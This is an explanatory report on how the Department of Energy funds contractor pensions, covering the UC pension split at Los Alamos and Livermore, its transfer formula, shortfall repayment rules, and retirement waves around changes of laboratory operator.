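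The Department of Energy asked for public comments in March 2007 and received about 475. Most came from current and retired contractor employees who opposed the policy, according to the department's *Summary of Comments on the March 27, 2007, Notice*. The policy notice expired that April while still suspended. In October, the department announced in *Contractor Employee Pension and Medical Benefits* (2007) that it had decided not to reissue the notice.

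The department had also prepared its case poorly. GAO found only limited evidence that officials had considered alternatives, the likely reaction or the effects on the department's work. Even the document recording the Deputy Secretary's approval didn't include the staff's reasons for recommending the policy. The department replied that it had done plenty of analysis, citing years of actuarial reports and correspondence, but GAO disagreed.

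The department still achieved much of what it intended with the notice through individual contracts. From 2005 to 2008, it awarded 14 contracts that limited new employees' benefits to 105 percent of those at comparable organizations. Contractors at weapons and cleanup sites generally responded by setting up separate benefits for new hires, usually without a traditional pension. The science laboratories mostly kept the same benefits for everyone because theirs were already close to the limit.

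### Who pays when a pension fund falls short

The department reimburses the sponsor's required contributions to the pension fund, so it bears most of the financial risk. Its annual accounts include the contractors' pension shortfalls, even though the plans belong to the contractors.

On September 30, 2025, the contractors' pension plans owed $50.4 billion in benefits and held $45.7 billion in assets, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025). They were about 90 percent funded, with a shortfall of $4.8 billion. Contractors contributed $923 million during the year, and the plans paid out $3.1 billion. The department expected contributions of just over $1 billion in fiscal year 2026.

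Retiree health care is funded differently, with contractors generally paying the bills as they come due and the department reimbursing them. Contractors owed an estimated $5.9 billion in future benefits, mostly for health care, and had set aside only $100 million. They contributed $372 million in 2025. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2004) had already noted the lack of advance funding, and GAO also criticized the department for not systematically reviewing the benefit information held at its sites.

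The pension shortfall depends heavily on interest rates. Accountants calculate how much money a plan would need today, invested at a given rate, to make its future payments. A payment of $1,000 due in ten years requires about $626 now at 4.8 percent, but only $602 at 5.2 percent. The Department of Energy's average rate rose from 4.8 to 5.2 percent in fiscal year 2025, which reduced its estimate of the shortfall by about $2.3 billion, about two and a half times what contractors paid that year.

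The same sensitivity has caused sharp swings before. GAO reported that the pension shortfall fell from $4.5 billion in 2006 to under $70 million in 2007, largely because of good investment returns. It also reported that in fiscal year 2009, after the financial crisis hit, the department reimbursed $750 million in pension costs, more than twice the previous year's amount and well above its budget. A bad year for investments can therefore reduce the money available for the research and cleanup that the department hires contractors to do.

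The department has limited control over this risk. Contractors choose which benefits to offer and how to invest the pension fund, but the department pays if the investments do badly. It mostly reimburses only the minimum contribution the law requires and must approve anything above that. This holds down the current year's bill but doesn't reduce the benefits the plans already owe.

Contractors bear some risk. The company must cover any shortfall in a commingled plan that comes from its private business, and the department can reject costs that break its rules. If a plan ends with money left after paying everything it owes, that money, less any taxes, goes back to the department.

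### Are the benefits too generous?

Both critics and officials of the Department of Energy have argued that it pays for above-market benefits for contractor employees. In 2007, the department said that these employees received better retirement benefits, on average, than federal employees. They also paid less toward their medical benefits than federal or private-sector workers did. The comparison with federal staff doesn't settle the question, because a laboratory hiring a reactor engineer may be competing with private industry.

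The department's own 105 percent test provides better evidence. In 2011, GAO reported that 16 contractors had exceeded the limit in the latest round of studies and that only one was expected to bring its benefits within it. Officials had no complete timetable for corrections and could waive them without using common criteria to justify the decision. GAO had earlier warned that such leniency could add billions of dollars in long-term costs.

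Benefits are harder to cut when they carry over from one contractor to the next. Unlike an ordinary successor employer, a new laboratory operator inherits plans that may be decades old and staff who stayed partly because of them.

The case for continuity is that the staff did not cause the change of operator. Many accepted their salaries expecting a pension that grows fastest late in a career, and a 55-year-old can't go back and save differently. If each competition put that pension at risk, experienced staff would also have a reason to leave when the new managers most needed them. The 2015 policy statement relies on this argument about retaining skills but doesn't estimate how many people would leave without the protection.

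The two positions are closer than the 2006 fight suggests, since the department's notice would have protected incumbents' existing pensions. The two sides disagreed about whether later hires should join the same plans and how firmly the department should enforce its ceiling. The department could restrict new hires' pensions without taking anything from existing staff at a changeover.

The drawback is that the limits for new hires save money slowly. In 2008, according to GAO, the Department of Energy expected no substantial effect on its costs for 20 to 30 years, because the limits mainly affected people at the start of their careers. The department's 2025 accounts are consistent with that forecast. Staff earned another $767 million in pension benefits that year, and the plans' total obligations were $50.4 billion, up from $27.5 billion in 2007. Those figures aren't adjusted for inflation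 or changes in interest rates, so they can't show whether the limits had begun to save money.

Giving new hires a 401(k) also moves the investment risk from the department to the employees. It may weaken their ties to the site, since they can take the account with them when they leave.

### The rules after August 2026

The Department of Energy revised many of its rules for laboratories in August 2026. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports about 58 revised or canceled directives, 34 of them in that laboratory's contract. The department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents the changes as a way to give scientists more time for research.

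One of the revisions replaced Order 350.1 with Order 350.1A, the Department of Energy's *Contractor Human Resource Management Programs* (2026), approved on August 5. The new order doesn't contain the 105 percent test. Officials must still evaluate benefit programs periodically and make sure their costs are reasonable, but the order sets no numerical limit.

The order keeps four financial safeguards for contracts that commit the department to continuing pension costs. The department's pension money and obligations must have separate accounts, surplus assets must return to the department, annual reimbursements must have a limit, and a contracting officer must approve plan changes. The order refers to a reimbursement limit "as specified herein" but apparently never specifies one. In practice, the contract clause sets the limit by tying reimbursement to the legal minimum contribution.

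The pension protection for incumbent employees still seems to be in place, because the new order cancels neither DOE-H-2001 nor the 2015 policy statement, which provide it. The order requires officials to review a new contractor's pay program within two years of its takeover.

Contractors move to the new rules at different times, because requirements from the old order remain binding wherever a contract includes them until the department modifies that contract. Fermilab's contract has listed the new order since August 18, 2026. The May 2025 pay clause also reached laboratories through individual contract changes, including one at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado.

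The 105 percent ceiling therefore still applies under contracts that contain it, such as Savannah River's. The new order also lets NNSA set its own policies for the weapons sites, so the ceiling could last longer there than at the science laboratories.

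## How a shared pension fund was divided at Los Alamos and Livermore

A successor contractor normally takes over a site's pension plan by becoming its new sponsor. The new contractors at Los Alamos in June 2006 and at Livermore in October 2007 could not do this because neither laboratory had its own plan. Laboratory staff belonged to the University of California Retirement Plan (UCRP), which also covered staff at the university's campuses and medical centers.

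The University of California kept its retirement plan (UCRP), each new company set up its own pension plan, and the parties had to work out how much money should move from UCRP to the new plans. UCRP held no separate assets for either laboratory, and a laboratory's "share" existed only in the university's internal accounts. The university's *Issues Resolution Memo No. 27.3* (2007) describes UCRP as a single plan in which former laboratory staff and former campus staff have the same legal standing, and all the assets are available to pay every retiree.

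### Keeping track of each laboratory's share

Those accounts went back to the early 1990s, when the Department of Energy asked for them. Each year the university took a laboratory's opening balance, added contributions and a proportional share of UCRP's investment returns, and subtracted benefits and expenses.

Livermore's balance grew from $1.49 billion in June 1991 to $5.60 billion in September 2007, according to the University of California's *Issues Resolution Memo No. 25.1* (2007), which includes the Livermore transfer agreement. Almost all the growth came from investments. Employer contributions over those 16 years totaled only about $212,000, because the Regents, the university's governing board, had decided in 1990 to suspend contributions whenever the plan was fully funded.

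University of California president Robert Dynes first proposed putting all of Los Alamos's employees, retirees and former staff into a new plan run by the university, according to the university's *Regents to Consider Proposal to Establish Separate Plan for LANL*. The pensions of those joining the new company would then have moved out of that plan. Instead, the retirees stayed in UCRP and the university tracked their money separately.

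### Who moved and who stayed

Clause H.008 of the university's contracts with the department set the rules for dividing the fund. Paragraph (f) applied when another contractor replaced the university. The Los Alamos version appears in the University of California's *Issues Resolution Memo No. 27.3.1* (2007), and the Livermore contract used the same formula.

Under the clause, UCRP kept its obligations to retirees, their survivors, people on disability income, former employees who hadn't yet claimed their pensions, and active employees who stayed with the university. Only the pensions of the other active employees could move to the successor's plan.

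At Livermore, employees who took jobs with the new company chose between two packages. Total Compensation Package 1 (TCP1) moved their past service into the company's pension plan, and about 3,900 people chose it. Total Compensation Package 2 (TCP2) left their earned pension at the university and gave them a 401(k) with matching contributions from then on. Anyone who chose TCP2 became a former employee under UCRP, even if they kept the same job at the lab.

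The people who moved gave up their claims on UCRP, with two exceptions. Some had small cash balances that the university had credited to them between 1992 and 2003, and that money stayed in UCRP until they left the laboratory. A divorced spouse with a court-ordered share of an employee's pension could also choose to leave that share in UCRP.

### The formula

The amount to transfer was

A − B,

where A is the market value of the assets assigned to the laboratory and B is the value of the pension obligations that UCRP keeps. The retirees' side gets enough to cover its obligations in full, and the successor's plan gets whatever is left.

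This was a default, and the clause left the final formula to negotiation, subject to California law and a ruling from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). But UCRP had to keep assets worth at least as much as the obligations it retained, so if the laboratory's investments had done badly before the changeover, the successor's plan would have started with too little money.

At Livermore the opposite happened. On September 30, 2007, the university's last day as operator, the calculation was

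$5,600,667,264 − $3,780,314,849 = $1,820,352,415.

The department then chose to leave $140 million of this in UCRP as a reserve against future shortfalls on the retirees' side. That reduced the transfer to

$1,820,352,415 − $140,000,000 = $1,680,352,415.

The actuaries' report of December 2007 has a different figure, $1,745,352,415, because the department had then chosen a reserve of only $75 million. The parties replaced the affected pages when they settled the agreement in March 2008. The agreement gives no reason for the larger reserve, but falling markets may have contributed. In the five months after the changeover, the retirees' side lost about $221 million on its investments, more than even the larger reserve.

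The same losses reduced the transfer, because the parties had agreed to adjust it for investment returns up to the day the money moved. By late March 2008 the university estimated the transfer at $1,563,255,652, about 7 percent less than the September figure. It planned to deliver $1.45 billion in securities on April 1 and the rest in cash during April.

### Why the new plan got more than it owed

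The pensions that moved were worth about $1.16 billion, but the new plan was due about $516 million more than that.

The extra money was Livermore's surplus. Its share of UCRP had more assets than obligations, and under A − B the whole surplus went to the successor's plan, apart from the reserve:

| September 30, 2007 | Obligations | Assets after the split | Assets ÷ obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
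| Staying in UCRP | $3,780 million | $3,920 million | 104% |
| Moving to the new plan | $1,164 million | $1,680 million | 144% |
| Total | $4,944 million | $5,601 million | 113% |

If the parties had instead split the assets in proportion to the obligations, both sides would have been 113 percent funded and only about $1.32 billion would have moved.

The choice of market value also affected the result. Pension actuaries often use a smoothed value of assets, which spreads unusual gains and losses over several years to keep contributions steadier. After a run of good returns, Livermore's smoothed assets were $5.08 billion, about $520 million below their market value. With the smoothed value as A, the formula would have given $1.30 billion before the reserve.

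The 144 percent overstates how well funded the new plan was. The actuaries had valued its obligations on UCRP's assumption that investments would earn 7.5 percent a year, and they warned that the new plan's own figure would almost certainly be different. Federal funding rules require a private plan to use interest rates based on corporate bonds. Those rates were lower at the time, which made the same pensions more expensive to fund. The $1.16 billion also left out most of what the staff would earn in later years. With that included, the actuaries put the cost of their pensions at about $1.62 billion, close to the amount due to be transferred.

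The retirees ended up on the side with the smaller funding cushion, but their pensions didn't depend on it because all of UCRP backed them. The department had the most at stake because it reimbursed pension costs on both sides. A surplus in the new plan would reduce what it had to pay there, but it would have to cover any shortfall on the retirees' side.

### What happens if the retirees' side runs short

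Each laboratory has a retained segment, which is the assets and obligations that stayed at the university for that laboratory's former staff. Appendix T, an addition to each of the university's old contracts, contains the rules for topping up these segments.

Under the Livermore version, the university's actuary compares the segment's assets, excluding the reserve, with the value of all the pensions it owes at the start of each plan year. If there is a shortfall, the parties spread it over seven equal annual payments with interest. A further shortfall the next year adds a second seven-year schedule. Once the segment is fully funded again, the remaining payments are canceled.

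Suppose that a segment is $70 million short, the interest rate is 7.5 percent and $20 million is left in the reserve. Seven equal year-end payments would be about $13.2 million each, and the reserve can cover the first. A year later the shortfall has grown to $80 million. The six payments still to come are worth about $62 million, so the new schedule has to cover the other $18 million, which adds $3.4 million a year. In the third year, good returns eliminate the shortfall. Ignoring any earnings on the reserve, the payments are:

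| Year | Shortfall | Payment due | From the reserve | From the department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 million less $10 million, or $70 million | $13.2 million | $13.2 million | $0 |
| 2 | $80 million | $16.6 million | $6.8 million | $9.8 million |
| 3 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A second test guards against the segment running out of cash. If its assets fall below three times the previous year's benefits and expenses, the payment must be large enough to close that gap, even if the seven-year schedule would require less.

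After the reserve is gone, the department has to reimburse the university within eight months of the end of the plan year. This duty is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it depends on Congress providing the money. The department promised to use its best efforts to request enough in the President's budget if it had no other funds it could legally use. The university doesn't have to pay UCRP until the department's money arrives.

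The University of California argued in 2007 that the department was unambiguously responsible for these pensions and that only the timing of its payments had been unclear. The university had an interest in that conclusion, since it was deciding whether the debt belonged in its own accounts. But the department's actions support the conclusion, because its audited accounts for 2006 already recognized responsibility for contractors' pension obligations and it then signed the repayment schedules.

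Retirees would still get their pension checks if a payment from Congress were late, because UCRP can use any of its assets to pay any retiree. The campuses would in effect lend the laboratory side the money until the department paid.

If the Livermore segment is "materially and consistently overfunded", the agreement lets either side ask for talks about what to do with the excess. Any transfer to the new company's plan can't exceed the amount in the reserve. After the last retiree or beneficiary dies, whatever remains goes to the department, if the IRS approves.

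### Los Alamos and the position today

Los Alamos went through the same process 16 months earlier. The university's contract there ended on May 31, 2006, and UCRP kept the pensions of people who had already retired or left, along with matching assets. The repayment terms for the two laboratories are nearly the same, and the University of California describes both as a yearly payment of one-seventh of any shortfall.

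Both arrangements are still in force. The University of California Retirement System's *Annual Financial Report 2024–25* (2025) confirms that the department reimburses contributions meant to fully fund each retained segment within seven years. UCRP as a whole was 90.1 percent funded in June 2025, up from 84.9 percent a year earlier.

That percentage is a poor guide to the funding of the retained segments. Most of UCRP's members work for the campuses and medical centers, where the Regents have often set contributions below their own funding target. In the year to June 2023, total contributions were about 85 percent of the target, according to Segal's *University of California Retirement Plan Actuarial Valuation and Review* (2023). Contracts with the department determine contributions to the laboratory segments, so their funding can be better or worse than the plan's average.

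The Livermore company's pension plan also continues. Lawrence Livermore National Security's *Form 5500* (2025), the annual report that private pension plans file with the government, lists the company as sponsor of a plan that took effect on October 1, 2007.

### Why the new pension couldn't be an exact copy

In clause H.008, the department agreed to require any successor to "permanently maintain" UCRP's terms for earning benefits, as far as the law allowed. The Livermore company's contract required a pension "substantially equivalent" to UCRP. Both requirements allowed differences because the new plan, unlike UCRP, had to comply with ERISA and the tax rules for private employers.

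Several features of UCRP had to change or needed a substitute:

- **Pensions for widows and widowers.** UCRP's standard pension for most laboratory staff continued at 25 percent for an eligible survivor. A private plan must normally pay a surviving spouse at least 50 percent, usually in exchange for a smaller pension while both are alive, unless the spouse agrees in writing to give this up.
- **Lump sums.** Members of UCRP could take cash instead of a monthly pension, and the actuaries valued that cash at an interest rate of 7.5 percent. At that rate, $1,000 due in ten years is worth $485 today. A private plan that offers lump sums must use legally prescribed rates. If the rate were 5 percent, the same $1,000 would be worth $614.
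- **Very large pensions.** Tax law capped the annual pension from either kind of plan at $180,000 in 2007, with adjustments for age and other circumstances. The university paid the excess through a special arrangement that only government employers can use, so a private company would have needed another method.
- **Disability and family benefits.** UCRP itself paid disability income, as well as income to some children and dependent parents of members who died. The Livermore company set up separate programs for disability and survivor income, probably because these benefits fit awkwardly into a private pension plan.

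The new plan also gained some protections. It was subject to ERISA's funding minimum, whereas the Regents can contribute less to UCRP than their actuary recommends. The company had to pay premiums to the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal insurer that covers private pensions up to a limit if a plan fails. UCRP has no such insurance, though it is backed by a large public university.

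Moving the pensions from one legal system to the other complicated the transfer. The company had to agree to return the money and the obligations to UCRP, as far as the law allowed, if the IRS rejected the new plan or the transfer, or if a court ordered it. The university's actuaries also had to certify that the split would meet the federal minimum for funding transferred pensions, even though UCRP was exempt from that rule.

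### Legal claims by staff and retirees

The parties expected possible lawsuits. Under the Livermore agreement, the department reimburses the university for the cost of claims over how it created and ran the retained segment, including disputes about the choice between TCP1 and TCP2. The agreement gives employees and retirees no right to enforce its terms. Clause H.008 likewise creates no new rights for them, so an employee would have had trouble enforcing in court the department's promise of "permanently" maintained benefits. Employees and retirees could still rely on any rights they had under other laws or the university's own promises.

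People who had retired from Livermore before the changeover kept their university pensions, but in 2008 the new company took over responsibility for their health coverage from the university. A group of them sued the university in what became a long case, arguing that it had promised them university health coverage for life.

A trial court dismissed the retirees' case, but a California appeals court revived it in Requa v. Regents of the University of California (2012), ruling that the retirees could try to prove that the university's conduct and statements over the years had created an implied contract. The appeals court didn't decide whether such a contract existed. The case continued as a class action, and the university eventually settled it.

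## Why staff retired before a change of operator, and how many did

Before the changeovers at Los Alamos and Livermore, staff who were old enough could start drawing their university pensions, and many did. Both laboratories had a retirement wave, a rise in retirements above the usual rate around a change of operator. At Livermore, 619 people retired in the three months before the new company took over, about as many as normally retired in two years.

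In a pension plan's records, "retired" means only that someone has started to collect a pension. Many of Livermore's new pensioners seem to have kept their jobs.

### Who counts as having left

When the operator changes, an employee can leave the old pension plan's active membership in several ways:

- stop working and live on the pension
- start drawing the pension and work for the new company at the same site
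- leave the pension untouched, so that it stops growing with further service, and work for the new company
- go to a different employer

The site loses retirees who stop working or go elsewhere, but keeps the rest at least for a while. Someone who draws a pension and stays appears as a loss in a count of retirements and as retained in a count of accepted job offers.

As a private company, Livermore's new operator couldn't provide some of the fire department's services to neighboring communities, so Alameda County hired the whole department and the laboratory bought fire service from the county. The firefighters changed employers but stayed at the same stations, according to the October 5 issue of the staff paper, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Newsline* (2007).

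### TCP1, TCP2 or retirement

The choice at both laboratories was between TCP1 and TCP2. The June 22 issue of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Newsline* (2007) gave the proposed terms for Livermore:

| | TCP1 | TCP2 |
|---|---|---|
| University pension | Past service moves to the company's pension | Stays at the university and stops growing with service |
| Pension for future work | Yes | No |
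| 401(k) | No employer match | Employer matches up to 6 percent of pay and adds a contribution based on service |
| Retiree health coverage | Employer subsidy for those who qualify | Subsidy based on service up to the changeover |

Health insurance and paid time off for current staff were the same in both.

Anyone who had already retired from the university's plan (UCRP), or had chosen to leave a pension there, could not join TCP1, according to the company's plan summary (LLNS, 2020).

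Retiring from UCRP apparently didn't rule out a job under TCP2. The October issue of the staff paper had a notice for employees who had "recently elected an October 2007 retirement" from UCRP. Under the notice, they could either transfer their unused sick leave to the new company or leave it with the university to increase their pensions. The first option would have been useful only to people who were going to work for the company.

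Employees didn't have to retire to protect the pension they had already earned, because under TCP2 it stayed with the university whether or not they retired. Retiring gave them a monthly income right away.

### The choice for a 58-year-old

A hypothetical chemist at Livermore is 58 and has 28 years of service. Her highest average pay over three years is $120,000 a year, or $10,000 a month. For simplicity, she gets no raises and would work for two more years.

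Her pension is her years of service, times an age factor, times her average pay. UCRP and the company's plan used the same age factors, which rise from 1.10 percent at age 50 to 2.22 percent at 58 and 2.50 percent at 60, then stop rising. If she retires from the university at 58, she gets

28 × 2.22% × $10,000 = $6,216 a month.

Under TCP1, she earns two more years of service and reaches the top age factor. At 60 she gets

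30 × 2.50% × $10,000 = $7,500 a month.

Under TCP2, she can leave her 28 years at the university until she is 60. Her service no longer grows, but her age factor does:

28 × 2.50% × $10,000 = $7,000 a month.

She can also take the university pension at 58 and keep working under TCP2. Her choices then look like this:

| | Monthly income from 58 to 60 | Monthly pension from 60 | Employer's 401(k) match over two years |
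|---|---|---|---|
| Retire and stop work | $6,216 | $6,216 | None |
| TCP1 | $10,000 | $7,500 | None |
| TCP2, pension delayed to 60 | $10,000 | $7,000 | $14,400 |
| TCP2, pension from 58 | $16,216 | $6,216 | $14,400 |

The match is what she would receive if she saved 6 percent of her pay. The table leaves out taxes, cost-of-living increases, the service-based 401(k) contribution and a reduction of about $80 to $100 a month after age 65 to account for Social Security.

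Drawing the pension while working raises her income by 62 percent for doing the same job. In return, she gives up $1,284 a month from age 60, compared with TCP1. By then she has already collected

24 × $6,216 = $149,184

in pension payments, so TCP1 wouldn't catch up until she was almost 70. If she got raises of 3 percent a year, TCP1 would catch up at about 67.

A colleague who is already 60, with 30 years of service and the same pay, has a much stronger case for drawing the pension. His age factor has stopped rising. Another year under TCP1 would add $250 a month to his pension, but he would forgo $90,000 in payments. Without raises, he would need 30 years to make that back.

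The incentive to retire before the change is weaker for younger staff. Someone aged 50 with 20 years of service would get a pension of only 22 percent of pay by retiring at once, but 50 percent for the same service if the pension started at 60.

A changeover let these employees collect a pension while keeping their jobs. Normally, people have to leave their employer to collect its pension. The Livermore company's own plan, for example, stops payments to retirees who return to work for any month in which they work 40 hours or more, except under some part-time agreements. When the university stopped running the laboratory, it was no longer the staff's employer, but they could stay in their jobs.

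Some may also have doubted that the new company's pension would stay as generous. According to LLNS, the company did begin deducting 5 percent of TCP1 members' pay in June 2012, and it raised this to 7 percent a year later. On the chemist's salary, the higher rate would cost $8,400 a year. The university could have changed its terms too, but higher contributions would have had little effect on someone already drawing a pension.

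### Los Alamos in 2005 and 2006

The wave of retirements at Los Alamos began before anyone knew who would win the contract or what the new benefits would be. As of July 2005, before bids were in, 178 employees had retired that fiscal year and another 298 retirements were pending, according to the Daily Nexus, the student newspaper of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

If all the pending retirements went through, the total would be 476, about 90 percent more than the year before. About 3 percent of the workforce had retired in each of the two previous fiscal years, so the new rate would be close to 6 percent. Laboratory spokesman James Rickman blamed the increase on anxiety about the competition and how it might affect the university's retirement package.

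University leaders and members of Congress visited the laboratory to ask staff to wait. Rickman summed up their message as "Hold your horses." The advice was reasonable because employees could still retire from the university in the spring of 2006, after seeing the new company's offer.

NNSA received more than 1,300 comments on the proposed benefits, about 600 of them on whether the package was substantially equivalent to the university's, and ruled that it was. The company planned to mail job offers by March 15, and employees had until May 15 to accept or decline, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NewsLetter* (2006). Anyone who wanted to retire before the takeover had to finish the paperwork by the end of May. The laboratory assigned extra personnel staff to help them, so it evidently expected high demand.

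By May 17, about 95 percent of employees had responded to their offers, according to Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006), which summarized a San Jose Mercury News report. The laboratory doesn't seem to have published how many accepted.

### Livermore in the summer of 2007

The records for Livermore are much better because the university's actuaries valued the pension plan on July 1, 2007, and again on October 1, the day of the takeover. Active membership fell by 9.1 percent in those three months. The University of California valuation accounts for the change as follows:

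| Active UCRP members at Livermore | |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2007 | 7,264 |
| Retired | −619 |
| Took their pension as a lump sum | −54 |
| Left without starting a pension | −110 |
| Joined or returned | +139 |
| Deaths, transfers and corrections | −18 |
| October 1, 2007 | 6,602 |

The retirement figure excludes the 54 people who took their pensions as a lump sum. Including them, 673 people cashed in or began drawing their pensions in three months, a few of them on disability income. Only 110 left without doing either, so there was no rush to other employers that summer.

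The number of people receiving benefits, including survivors and disabled staff, rose by 13.3 percent to 5,402. The total they received rose faster, by 19.7 percent, because the new pensioners had earned larger pensions, averaging roughly $4,700 a month compared with about $3,500 for people who had already retired.

The valuation also allows an estimate of how many people started receiving benefits in a normal year. About 2,120 of the 5,402 had started within the previous five years. Excluding those who started that summer leaves about 1,480, or roughly 310 a year.

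The 6,602 people who were still active members on October 1 then fell into these groups:

| Choice | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the company's pension (TCP1) | 3,907 | 59% |
| Left a vested pension at the university, under 59 | 1,801 | 27% |
| Left a vested pension at the university, 59 or over | 146 | 2% |
| Had no vested pension and didn't choose TCP1 | 748 | 11% |

Livermore employees had a vested pension, one they would keep after leaving, once they had worked there for five years. Another 36 people on leave chose TCP1, bringing the total to 3,943. The actuaries assumed that the 146 older employees would start drawing their pensions at once, which would bring the number of new pensioners around the changeover to about 820.

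Long service didn't make people more likely to choose TCP1. Those who chose it averaged 11.4 years of service, compared with about 13 years for those who didn't, even though the latter group included 748 people with very little service. Many mid-career employees were apparently willing to give up further growth in a traditional pension, perhaps because they liked the 401(k) match or trusted the university more than the new company.

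The laboratory's director, George Miller, gave staff different figures that October. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that 99.1 percent of the workforce had accepted their job offers and had split about evenly between the two packages. The pension records cover only active UCRP members, so they show more people choosing TCP1. TCP2 also included people outside that group, such as staff on short appointments who had never joined the pension plan and, probably, people who had just retired from it.

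### How many of Livermore's retirees kept working

The acceptance rate is hard to reconcile with a mass departure. The company mailed more than 7,700 offers, so a refusal rate of 0.9 percent would mean that only about 70 people refused. Nearly ten times as many took their pensions that summer. Some may have retired too early to be counted in the acceptance rate, but others must have taken their pensions and also accepted the company's offer.

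The laboratory's records of departures support this. About 600 people left in a normal year. In the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2007, the number who left was "much smaller than in a normal year", according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *2007 Annual Report*. If all 673 new pensioners had stopped working there, they alone would have exceeded the normal figure. However, some may have had a retirement date of October 1, which would put them in the next year's count.

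Livermore's workforce fell from 8,057 in October 2006 to 7,104 in March 2008, according to Mason's *Layoffs Likely at Livermore Lab* (2008). The drop of 953 included 450 supplemental and fixed-term workers and 215 permanent employees who had just left with severance packages. Retirement and all other causes therefore account for a net loss of fewer than 300 people over 17 months.

New hires could have hidden some departures, since 114 people joined the pension plan in the summer of 2007 alone. Even so, a large share of the new pensioners, perhaps most, probably stayed at work. Nobody seems to have published an exact count.

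### Other reasons for the waves

Both laboratories had many employees who could retire. At Livermore, about 2,060 of the employees still active on October 1 were eligible because they were at least 50 and had five years of service. Another 673 had just taken their pensions, so around a quarter of the roughly 2,730 eligible employees retired in a single summer. The workforce's age explains why so many could retire, but not why two years' worth of retirements came in three months.

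**Discontent with management** complicates the Los Alamos figures, because some of the people who retired in 2005 may have been reacting to the director, retired admiral Pete Nanos, and not to the competition for the contract. Nanos resigned that May after two years of trying to fix the laboratory's financial and management problems. Many scientists disliked his tough style, and many were considering early retirement, according to Rankin's *Los Alamos scientists face future*. The two causes are also hard to separate because the department had put the contract out to bid over alleged mismanagement.

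Most of the budget cuts at Livermore came too late to explain the retirements in the summer of 2007. NNSA told its sites to prepare for possible workforce cuts that September. In early October, Miller still hoped that normal turnover would be enough and thought the laboratory was highly unlikely to offer severance pay to staff who volunteered to leave. Then the laboratory's budget for fiscal year 2008 came in about $100 million lower, and it decided to cut its size by about 10 percent. Staff may have expected cuts, because the laboratory had been restricting hiring since fiscal year 2006, but they couldn't have known how large the cuts would be.

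Livermore offered voluntary severance early in 2008, hoping that 750 permanent employees would accept. Only 215 did, possibly because many of the people most willing to leave had already gone or were already drawing pensions on top of their salaries. The laboratory then sent about 3,200 employees legally required warnings that they might lose their jobs, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Miller announces next step workforce restructuring*. It laid off 440 full-time staff, The UCSD Guardian reported. These people left months after the changeover, so they should not be counted in the retirement wave.

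But the changeover did help cause the layoffs. The laboratory gave both the cost of the new management contract and the smaller budget as reasons. Los Alamos had the same problem a year earlier. In September 2006 its director warned of about $175 million in extra costs for pay and benefits, state taxes and the management fee (Los Alamos National Laboratory (2006)). Under the bidding rules, the fee alone was to rise from about $8.7 million a year to between $53 million and $79 million. By October, the new operator expected to cut hundreds of jobs, according to Physics Today's *$200 million deficit leading to job cuts at Los Alamos lab* (2006).

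A new operator can therefore persuade nearly everyone to accept a job and still shrink the workforce soon afterwards because the site costs more to run.

### Was there a brain drain?

Manny Trujillo, president of the local union at Los Alamos, warned in CWA's *'Brain Drain' at Los Alamos Lab Endangers National Security* that the pension changes were driving "thousands" of people out of a workforce of 10,000. He argued that employees had to choose between a less secure pension under the new company and a frozen university pension with a "lesser plan" for the future. The union was suing over the changes at the time, so it had a reason to stress the damage.

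Retirements totaled 476 in mid-2005, counting all those still pending, so the available counts don't support "thousands". That was almost a year before the takeover, though, and more people probably retired in the final months.

The report that no brain drain had occurred had a different weakness. It relied on the 95 percent response rate, which showed only that most staff had returned their forms. An employee could return the form to turn the job down, and the laboratory had urged people to reply early so that the payroll would be ready on June 1 (Los Alamos National Laboratory). The rate also missed anyone who had retired before the offers went out.

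Neither side measured how much expertise the laboratory lost. Livermore's pension records give a rough idea of how much was at risk. In the summer of 2007, the average service of active members fell from 13.1 to 12.1 years. Multiplying average service by the number of members gives a 16 percent drop in combined service, from about 95,000 years to about 80,000. The drop was steepest in a small group who had served for an average of 29 years and whose university jobs were outside Social Security. That group shrank from 242 members in July to 127 in October.

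If all these people had stopped working, Livermore would have lost a great deal of knowledge quickly. Those who stayed could still pass on what they knew, but the pension no longer gave them much reason to remain, because they could leave at any time and keep the same monthly payment.

The 2008 layoffs mainly affected administrative and operations staff, not scientists. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Fiscal Year 2008 Performance Evaluation Report* (2008) criticized "unacceptable losses" of senior managers in the new company's first year. It also faulted the company for postponing pay changes meant to help recruit and retain staff. But the agency rated the laboratory's mission work, which included nuclear weapons, nonproliferation and research, "Outstanding" for the same year.

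## Changes of operator in which the pension was not broken up

If uncertainty about pensions caused the retirement waves of 2006 and 2007, retirements should stay near their usual level when the existing pension plan continues under a new sponsor. Four later changeovers allow a rough check: Sandia in 2017, Los Alamos again in 2018, Pantex in November 2024 and Fermilab in January 2025. NNSA has described the departures at Sandia and Los Alamos in some detail, but nobody seems to have published a count for Pantex or Fermilab.

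### Sandia, 2017

Sandia National Laboratories, based in Albuquerque, New Mexico, designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. Lockheed Martin had run it since 1993. In December 2016, NNSA gave the contract to a Honeywell subsidiary, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS).

Sandia Lab News (2017), the laboratory's own paper, reported in the first week of January that the new contract would not affect vested pensions. The request for bids required the winner to become the sponsor of the existing plans, and members would stay in those plans or comparable ones. Union members' benefits would continue under their current agreements until the new contractor had negotiated with the unions.

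NNSA had planned a four-month transition but approved its start only in late January, according to *NNSA Approves Sandia Transition Activities for Honeywell Subsidiary* (Tabirian, 2017). That left a little over three months before the takeover on May 1. NTESS now maintains the benefit plans and can change or end them, subject to the law and union agreements, according to a notice from Sandia National Laboratories.

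Sandia's workforce grew throughout the change of operator, from about 10,650 regular employees in September 2016 to 11,471 two years later. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2020 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2019) reports that retirements rose between fiscal years 2015 and 2018, but attributes the rise to an aging workforce and a return to historical rates, and doesn't mention the new operator as a cause. The plan does attribute extra departures at Los Alamos to a change of operator, so it would probably have mentioned a similar effect at Sandia if anyone there had noticed one.

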